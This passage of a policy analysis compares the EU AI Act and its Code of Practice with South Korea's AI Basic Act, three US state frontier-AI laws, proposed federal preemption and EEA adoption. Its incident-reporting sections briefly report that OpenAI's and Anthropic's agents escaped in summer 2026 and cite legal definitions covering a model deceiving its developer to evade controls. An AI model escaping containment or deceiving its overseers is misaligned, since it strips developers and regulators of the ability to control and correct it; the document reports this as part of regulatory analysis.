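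In 2026, companies also released several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. As with Mythos, the Act may not apply to such a model at all if none of those organisations is in Europe.

### Did the Code of Practice change what developers do?

Nearly all the leading Western developers now publish safety frameworks for the models they sell worldwide and test those models for severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice asks for both. Greenleaf names Anthropic as an example of a company that voluntarily extends EU rules to its global operations.

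The dates suggest a different explanation, that the Code recorded much of what the leading developers were already doing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before EU lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The experts who wrote the Code released their first draft in November 2024 and the final version in July 2025, so they had several companies' frameworks to work from.

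Meta's behaviour supports this view. It refused to sign the Code but had published a safety framework in February 2025, five months before the Code was finished. If the Code were the main reason for such frameworks, Meta would be the least likely of these companies to have one.

Developers may have acted partly because they expected regulation, in Europe or at home. The EU had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and a company that helps set the standard early may end up with rules it can accept. The dates don't rule this out, but they make it hard to credit the Code itself for what developers did.

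Incident reporting is newer, and the Code is more likely to have prompted it, since OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their escaped agents before they told the public. A company can easily limit these reports to Europe, because it doesn't have to send a copy to any other government. But it has to notice an incident before it can report one, and it would make little sense to watch for escaping agents only when a European customer was involved.

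The AI Office recently asked questions about theft and escapes, which are even harder for companies to handle differently by region. If those questions led OpenAI to build a more secure test environment in California, everyone would benefit, because the company would have no reason to keep a weaker one for American customers. So far, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have changed its practices worldwide because of a European request.

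Even if the Code only recorded existing practice, it could still matter, because companies can weaken voluntary practices. A developer that has signed it can't drop outside testing as quietly as before, at least for models it sells in Europe, because the AI Office could ask why. If the company sells the same model everywhere, this would also give people outside Europe some protection against weaker practices.

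It will be difficult to measure whether companies apply European rules outside Europe, partly because California has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. A company that keeps its framework up to date may be doing so to comply with European rules, to comply with California's, or for its own reasons.

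## Have other countries copied the EU's AI law?

A company that applies European rules abroad by choice can stop doing so, but if another country writes those rules into its own law, every company selling there has to follow them. South Korea has gone furthest in writing EU rules into its own law, which took effect in January 2026. It borrowed mostly from the EU's rules on software for uses like hiring and lending, and drew its rules on frontier models from other sources.

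### Telling a copy from a coincidence

Governments can end up with similar laws because they face the same technology and read the same reports. Five kinds of evidence help to show whether one of them copied:

- Definitions: South Korea's law describes an AI system much as the AI Act does, as something that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying levels of autonomy, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). But the EU adapted its own definition from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that includes South Korea, so the match proves little.
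- Risk tiers: the AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones. Lawmakers could draw up such a list in many ways, so a close match is better evidence.
- Cited sources: drafters sometimes say which foreign laws they worked from. This is usually the best evidence.
- Timing: the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so a text from before then can't be a copy. A later date proves nothing by itself.
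- Technical assistance: if EU officials or EU-funded consultants helped to draft a law, a resemblance is unlikely to be chance.

### Where South Korea's law came from

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024. There is strong evidence that its drafters worked from the EU text, much of it from Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who sits on the president's AI strategy council. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) writes that South Korea modelled the law on the EU's AI Act but made it less strict. The science ministry asked Park for advice right after the Commission published its proposal in 2021, and Park advised against mirroring it. On July 1, 2021, 23 assembly members introduced a bill for an AI law.

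The government seems to have taken the design of its AI law, a single set of rules for all sectors, from the EU. The idea of having a law was its own, since it had already announced plans for one in December 2019. Park attributes the choice of design to domestic politics rather than European pressure or help. The ministry wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority to a new field, while civic groups and progressive lawmakers wanted European-style safeguards. Park campaigned against the European design and so has a reason to stress its influence, but the ministry's own guidelines support the account by citing the AI Act as a source for the duties on sensitive uses, alongside an American risk framework and a Korean standards body's guide.

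The drafters also borrowed from outside the EU. The bill used the term "high-risk" AI until late 2024, when the assembly replaced it with "high-impact", a term from a Canadian bill.

### What it took and what it left out

The Korean list of high-impact uses overlaps heavily with the EU's high-risk list. Both cover hiring, credit, schools, public services, energy, water and police use of biometric data. Only the EU list has entries for migration and the courts. The Korean act requires companies that provide high-impact AI to manage its risks, explain its results as far as they technically can, assign people to oversee it and keep records. It also requires them to label AI-generated content.

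South Korea left out all of the EU's bans, although civic groups had asked for them. It also left out the EU's distinction between companies that build an AI system and companies that use it in their work, and this second omission has had odd results.

Suppose a developer builds hiring software, a startup resells it and a shipping company uses it to choose among applicants. The EU's AI Act gives the developer and the shipping company duties that protect the applicants. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, the shipping company counts as a "user", so the developer and the startup have to protect the shipping company. The Korean act's only provision written for the applicants is an impact assessment, which it merely asks companies to try to carry out.

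A bank that builds its own lending software might escape South Korea's AI Basic Act altogether by arguing that it provides loans, not AI. The lawyer Kang Ji-won raised this problem at a seminar in Seoul in November, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI go?").

The ministry also used its guidelines to narrow the high-impact category, mostly to systems that work without human intervention. It says few products other than highly automated cars now qualify.

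### The Korean rules for frontier models

Article 32 of the Korean act covers the most capable systems. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. Article 55 of the EU act imposes much the same duties, but also requires developers to protect their models from theft, which the Korean article doesn't mention.

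The EU seems to have had less influence here. Park traces the article to the declarations from the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and partly to a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The Korean government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the EU's figure. It took the number from an American national security memorandum, according to Asia Business Daily. So a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the Korean rule.

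To meet the standard, a system above the threshold must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and significant harm to life, safety or fundamental rights. Before the decree was final, the newspaper reported that no model anywhere met the standard. Park, however, cites Epoch AI's estimates of 3.8 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, both released in 2025. Park calls these figures speculative, and developers rarely publish the true ones. No Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026.

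South Korean officials called the law's article a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That is true only if the EU is excluded, because its duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Yes | None |
| Rules for sensitive uses apply from | December 2027 or later | January 2026 |
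| Compute threshold for frontier duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, plus two further tests |
| Highest fine for a frontier developer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Foreign developers | Covered; must appoint a representative | Covered; must appoint a representative above a certain size |

In 2026, the Commission could fine Alphabet up to about 600,000 times the Korean maximum. Korea's science minister can also order a company to correct or suspend a service, which would hurt a developer with millions of Korean customers far more than the fine.

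The ministry has put off fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes documents in which officials promise an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The act reaches activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of these conditions, which the US government sets out for exporters in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

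- Total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- Revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- An average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year
- A past fine for ignoring an order from the ministry

The leading American developers would easily meet at least one of these tests. A small foreign laboratory with a dangerous model and few Korean customers might meet none, though the act's other duties would still apply to it.

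### Laws and bills elsewhere

| Country | Stage | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law passed December 10, 2025; in force since March 1, 2026 | One law for all sectors |
| Peru | Law passed July 2023; detailed regulations in force since January 22, 2026 | One law for all sectors, with echoes of the EU text |
| Japan | Law passed 2025 | Little; relies on guidance rather than penalties |
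| Brazil | Senate approved a bill in late 2024; lower house still reviewing it in early 2026 | Strong; sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk |
| Chile | Lower house approved a bill; Senate still reviewing it in early 2026 | Greenleaf's example of a legislature emulating the EU |
| Canada | Bill lapsed January 6, 2025 | Similar approach |

Most of the dates come from Park, who groups these countries by whether they regulate AI with one law for every sector or adapt the rules of each sector separately. A law's design is weaker evidence of copying than a drafter's testimony. Vietnam's law, for example, came after the EU's and covers all sectors, but neither fact shows that its drafters worked from the European text. Vietnam had also put AI rules into a broader law on digital technology in June 2025, then replaced them six months later.

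The evidence of copying is stronger for Peru, but it concerns a draft. Peru's law predates the final AI Act by almost a year, so anything the law itself borrowed must have come from the earlier European proposals.

Japan's AI law promotes research and use, and the government steers companies through guidance. The law therefore places no duties comparable to the EU's on frontier developers, Japanese or foreign. India, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom have avoided a single law covering all AI. Switzerland plans to prepare a bill by the end of 2026, but the bill is meant to carry out the Council of Europe's AI convention, mostly by changing the rules for particular sectors.

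Canada's bill died when the government ended the session of parliament, but South Korea had already taken the term "high-impact" from it.

### Few imitators or many borrowers?

Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA argues that the AI Act is "inspiring few others". In an undated article, evidently from 2025, Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and that Peru had laws resembling the EU's but little capacity to enforce them. The article treats Canada's bill as alive, but it had already lapsed, which strengthens Bologa's argument by leaving one fewer imitator. But Vietnam has passed an AI law since the article appeared.

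Bologa gives several reasons for the lack of interest. The AI Act combines product-safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even EU lawyers struggle to interpret. The EU also acted before international talks had settled much, and its rules make companies pay for assessments before they sell anything.

Another reason is that copying the AI Act doesn't bring the kind of reward that copying EU privacy law did. According to Crum, many countries adopted rules like the GDPR partly to keep personal data flowing to and from the EU. By contrast, a Brazilian company that sells AI in Europe has to meet the AI Act's rules whether or not Brazil passes a similar law. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, complains that countries feel compelled to adopt EU digital rules to gain access to the European market. For the AI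 Act this pressure looks weak, except on countries that have to adopt EU law as part of joining that market.

Crum expects a looser pattern, called experimentalist governance, in which regulators face the same uncertainty, watch each other and copy selectively. On this view, adopting part of the AI Act is normal, not a failed imitation. Crum's August 2025 argument draws on theory and the text of the Act, without counting foreign laws, but South Korea fits it well because it combined a European design with a Canadian term, Californian ideas and an American number.

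Crum thought other countries might well copy the EU's bans, because they are among the few concrete rules in the Act. But South Korea skipped the bans and copied the long, procedural part on sensitive uses. Crum's broader theory is hard to refute, since almost any mixture of borrowing and difference would fit it.

Writers disagree about South Korea. *Korea's new AI law*, from the Brussels trade policy think tank ECIPE, stresses that the act sets only broad principles and puts its duties on developers and sellers, not on businesses that use AI. Park would agree that those businesses are left out, but blames the ministry's later guidelines and thinks the assembly meant to cover them. Both can be right, because the law started close to the European model and then moved away from it. South Korea is therefore an imitator if the test is whether its government started from the AI Act, but not if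 the test is whether companies there now face European duties.

### Did the EU's delay change other governments' plans?

There is no documented case of another government postponing its AI rules because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, and the dates in South Korea suggest that the EU's decision did not have this effect there.

A member of South Korea's assembly proposed a three-year delay in April 2025, but the bill didn't win enough support in committee. On September 9 the science ministry refused to suspend the act's duties and offered a grace period on fines instead (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). The grace period can't have been a response to the European Commission's own proposed delay, which came on November 19. The ministry refused again on December 24, while the European proposal was pending (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea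 sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Vietnam passed its law three weeks after the Commission's proposal and brought it into force the following March.

The delay may have had a milder influence. Park lists the Commission's proposal among several signs of a worldwide move towards lighter rules, which strengthened the Korean law's critics. The ministry also plans to revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template for its own assessments, which the EU now has less reason to do quickly.

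The amendment that loosened the EU's law also bans, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

South Korean politicians have kept arguing about their AI law since July, mostly over domestic problems. Assembly members introduced nine amendments between June 22 and August 3, 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labels"). Some would relax the labelling rules. Another would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and it might apply to models below the compute threshold.

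On November 6, the South Korean president's AI strategy council decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for urgent threats to life or basic rights that existing law can't handle, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation to put amending existing laws first").

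### What copies add for frontier developers

No leading frontier developer is based in South Korea or any of the countries in this section's tables. For OpenAI or Google, a copied law is another foreign law, and its influence on them depends on how much they value that market. A developer that already tests its models for the EU could send much of the same material to the South Korean government with little extra work. A copied law would have more effect if a developer sold a model in South Korea but not in Europe, because the Korean duties would then apply without the European ones.

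The Korean government would probably hesitate to suspend an American model. In August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the strategy council's standing vice chairman, warned that the United States could again restrict exports of its best models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Fear of losing access to these models would weaken any Korean threat to suspend them.

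Copied laws could matter more if one of these countries produced its own frontier developer. South Korea is trying to do so through a state programme to build frontier models, which should start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.1 billion), according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). If it succeeds, the resulting company would be subject to Article 32 at home, though the ministry enforcing it would be part of the government that funded the model.

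## Do American state laws impose the same duties?

Korean and European regulators can threaten OpenAI with the loss of a foreign market, but California's attorney general can sue the company in its home state, without help from a foreign court. Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in California.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. The laws require much of what the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice does, such as a published safety framework and reports on serious incidents. However, they cover fewer models and fewer kinds of harm, and their fines are far smaller.

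### Three laws with the same core

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

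Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law also takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a safety framework or pay for audits until a year later. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer that crosses the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. But the main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller one would risk little by doing neither.

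According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI legislation, a large developer must:

- Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally.
- Review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
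- Publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of any outside evaluators' part in them, when it releases a new model.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law contain nearly identical lists.

A company that violates its own framework breaks the law, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes its reasons. The states set no minimum standard for frameworks, so a cautious company may bind itself more tightly than a careless one. SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, found practices at every company it rated "weak to very weak", and the best scored 34%. In May 2026 New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would set minimum standards.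 Another New York bill would add outside verification.

None of the three laws lets a state stop a company from releasing a model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of high-risk models, but lawmakers removed that provision.

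### Incidents, audits and fines

California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped in the summer of 2026, so the companies could plausibly argue that California's law did not require them to report the escapes, even though they told the European Commission.

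Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits. Each year from January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with which it has no financial ties. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

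NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own published standards. They won't necessarily test the models. Under the EU's Code, independent evaluators normally examine a model's abilities and safeguards before release. They might find that a company's tests missed something, even if an Illinois auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised.

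California considered mandatory outside evaluation in 2025 and dropped it. In September 2026, according to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
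|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission |
| Revenue test for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
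| Outside checks | Company must disclose whether it used them | Company must disclose whether it used them | Yearly audit of compliance | Normally an independent evaluation of the model |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

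California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Alphabet took in that much revenue every 80 seconds in 2025. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a state lawsuit would embarrass any company, but the fine itself would not deter a large developer.

### How close are they to the European duties?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI. Six are state bills, including the three that became law and the vetoed SB 1047. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine have four elements in common:

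- The developer adopts a safety framework.
- It publishes the framework, sometimes with redactions.
- It assesses the risks of its models.
- It takes measures to reduce those risks.

All of them except Anthropic's proposal also require security against theft.

The EU and state laws differ much more in which models they cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' 10^26. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between the two thresholds, which the EU would cover but the states would not. It listed only three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice reach only those two companies. Two is probably too low, because Epoch AI can estimate the computing power behind only some models, and nobody outside the companies knows the exact number.

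The American laws also cover fewer kinds of risk than the European rules. They address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human oversight, and models that evade control. The European rules add large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The state laws differ most from the Code in how they define catastrophe. Under the three state laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a model gave a patient dangerous medical advice that caused the patient's death, a developer that has signed the Code would have ten days to report the death to the AI Office. The state laws would probably require no report, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and the harm falls far short of the catastrophic threshold.

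State law is clearer than the AI Act on models that a company uses only in-house. The Act exempts research before release, and the Commission and lawyers disagree about how far that exemption goes. California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A company's framework must cover extensive internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the company must report on its assessments even if it never sells the model. If a Californian company uses an unreleased model to write its code for six months, the state should learn of the risks during that time, while the AI Office might have to wait for a European release.

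### Did the duties come from Europe?

The dates alone don't show whether the EU's Code influenced SB 53. Some companies were publishing safety frameworks before the Code existed. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the final Code came out, and it became law two months after the Code's release.

The bill texts are better evidence. SB 53's findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost word for word. California's findings also credit the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that group's recommendations,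 which centred on transparency. SB 53's findings don't mention the EU.

The computing threshold also suggests that the states did not work from the AI Act. Their figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, whereas the AI Act uses 10^25.

The Seoul commitments, which 20 companies have now signed, seem closer to the state laws. The companies promised to write and publish frameworks, assess and reduce risks, and withhold models whose risks they judged unacceptable. The states made all of these promises binding except the last. Anthropic acted consistently with its Seoul promise when it held back its Mythos model in April 2026, but no authority could have compelled it to do so.

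CSIS attributes the resemblance to "coevolution" instead of a Brussels effect, meaning that the same small group of companies, academics and campaigners shaped each text. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote California's expert report and was vice chair of the Code's working group on transparency. CSIS has some reason to play down Europe's part, because its study urges the US government not to see these laws as imported European rules. But the bill texts support its account, and Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the study, now advises a political group in the European Parliament.

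Europe's Code may still have helped SB 53 indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in the summer of 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. A company that had just promised the EU a safety framework could hardly tell California legislators that writing one was too burdensome. This is a guess about the lobbying, and none of the bill's sponsors has described it that way.

There is far better evidence that American states copied each other. Newsom presented California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Illinois modelled its law substantially on California's and New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Similar bills were pending in Massachusetts and Michigan in mid-2026. Copying therefore works well as a way to spread AI rules within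 the United States, but it began with California's law.

### Would following European rules be enough?

No. None of the three laws accepts compliance with the AI Act or the Code as a substitute for its own duties. Each has a clause that lets a developer follow another set of rules instead, but only federal ones:

- California can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict on reporting incidents. A developer that follows it has met California's reporting duty, but not its other duties.
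- New York has the same arrangement, and the developer must also send the state copies of its federal reports.
- Illinois lets a designated federal rule stand in for the whole act, but only if the rule also requires independent audits.

A developer can reuse much of its paperwork. It could publish one safety framework that meets both Californian and European requirements, and the state laws allow it to put its disclosures in the document it already publishes with each new model. But a dispute in California would be about California's law, and a finding by EU regulators that the developer had complied with European rules would not settle it.

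European ideas could still enter through international standards. Companies must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate those standards. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, taking into account thresholds in international standards and federal law. If the legislature adopted a recommendation to lower the threshold to 10^25, many more models would fall under the law.

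### The federal threat

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order targets laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". It created a task force to sue states and threatened to restrict some of their federal funding. A president can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July.

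The president can't override state AI laws, but Congress could, because a valid federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. The main proposals since then would override state law and impose some federal duties.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year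 preemption of state laws* (2026).

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed in July. It could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

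In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Most of Amodei's proposals go further than any state law. The power to block training also goes further than the AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict only a model's availability on the European market.

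### Lower duties, or the same duties everywhere?

A federal law would add little by spreading the existing duties to more states. A safety framework that OpenAI publishes in California is public in Texas too, and SB 53 requires the company to follow it for its frontier models wherever it sells them. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, already describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The developers' location in California matters more for the laws' national reach than the three states' share of the American AI market, which lawmakers estimate at roughly 40%, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

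Whether a federal override would weaken supervision depends on the duties it puts in place of the state ones. According to CSIS, the Obernolte–Trahan draft builds its frontier rules around the same core as the state laws. It would also require audits twice as often as Illinois does. The Senate draft would go further by letting the federal government block a release, which no state can do. An override with no federal duties, like the 2025 moratorium, would leave developers with only voluntary promises in the United States.

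Even a strong federal law would have a drawback if it kept the states from acting. Illinois added audits a few months after New York accepted weaker requirements, and New York senators are already trying to tighten their own law. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law in that time, so a federal standard written in 2027 might stay unchanged for years while the models changed. The three-year limit in the House draft would reduce this problem.

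Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Pritzker, a Democrat, said when he signed the Illinois law that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. But a bill would need Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the elections could also lead to a federal standard. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, the AI Act, which Congress can't repeal, would be the main law still requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to assess their models for severe risks.

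## Can market access be made conditional on another state's AI rules?

The AI Act imposes duties on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on the American government. Both companies could still sell in Europe by meeting those duties, even if the United States abolished all its AI rules. The EU could in principle go further and admit a model only if the developer's home country had adequate AI rules. Governments have set similar conditions on transfers of personal data and on trade in aircraft, fish and refrigerants, and some of these worked very well.

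### Adopting the law as the price of membership

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). In return, they must keep adopting the EU laws that affect that market, according to the Norwegian government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*. A committee of the three countries and the EU adds each law to the EEA Agreement. It added 388 legal acts in the six months to May 2026, and 595 more were waiting in April, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2026).

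The AI Act is among the laws that the three countries have yet to adopt. According to the Norwegian ministry's assessment, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* ("The AI regulation on European rules for artificial intelligence"), Norway must accept the text as it stands, apart from technical adaptations. Norway sent the European Commission its views on the draft but had no vote on it.

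| Country | Position of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Norway | Government consulted on a national AI law in June 2025 and missed its target of late summer 2026; it hopes to send parliament a bill in spring 2027 |
| Iceland | Waiting for the joint EEA decision |
| Liechtenstein | Waiting for the joint EEA decision, which its digital innovation office counts among the conditions for carrying out its AI strategy |

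The law firm BAHR thinks the Norwegian law is unlikely to take effect before the middle of 2027 (*The EU AI Act*). Teige (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the Norwegian government opened another consultation on October 30, 2026, this time on the EU's July amendments.

Frontier models cause a particular legal difficulty because the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose models. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have not generally accepted that EU institutions can give orders to companies on their territory. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, a separate body in Brussels, does that job for them. The Norwegian ministry therefore concluded that the EEA decision needs special wording on the AI Office's powers. A draft Commission decision on the EU's crypto-assets law provides a model by giving the EFTA authority a role alongside the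 EU's financial supervisors.

Membership is a strong incentive, but adoption can still be slow. In May 2026, the Joint Committee's list of unresolved cases still included a 2003 EU regulation on genetically modified food. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* reports complaints in Norway that the law is driving AI companies out of the country, but the government has continued with it.

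The nine candidates for EU membership face a broader version of the same demand. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Türkiye and Ukraine must each bring their law into line with all EU law, including the AI Act, though they can negotiate extra time for some of it. Until a candidate joins, the AI Act has no direct legal force there, and its government decides when to copy it. Ukraine's digital ministry announced in 2023 that it would start with voluntary tools for companies and follow with a law modelled on the EU's.

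For OpenAI or Google, extending the EU's AI rules to the EEA countries and candidates for EU membership makes the European market somewhat larger without adding new kinds of duty. The three EEA countries outside the EU together have about six million people. None of them, and none of the candidates, is home to a leading frontier developer, and neither the United States nor China is going to apply for membership.

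### Recognition: what Japan and South Korea changed

A country that doesn't want to join the EU may still want the EU to recognise its law as good enough. The GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data out of Europe. The Commission can lift the restriction for a whole country by adopting an adequacy decision, a finding that the country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without one, a company usually needs special contract terms or another approved safeguard before it can send its European customers' data home.

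Japan obtained its EU adequacy decision in January 2019. It had created an independent data protection authority in a 2015 reform and then adopted extra rules for data that arrives from the EU. For example, Japanese companies have to treat a European's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive information, and they face tighter limits on passing the data to a third country. These extra rules do not cover data collected in Japan from Japanese customers, so much of what Japan conceded protects only Europeans.

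South Korea made a larger concession. Its adequacy talks with the European Commission stalled because its privacy regulator lacked independence and enforcement powers. In 2020 the National Assembly rewrote the law to give the regulator both, a reform that also protects Koreans. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in December 2021.

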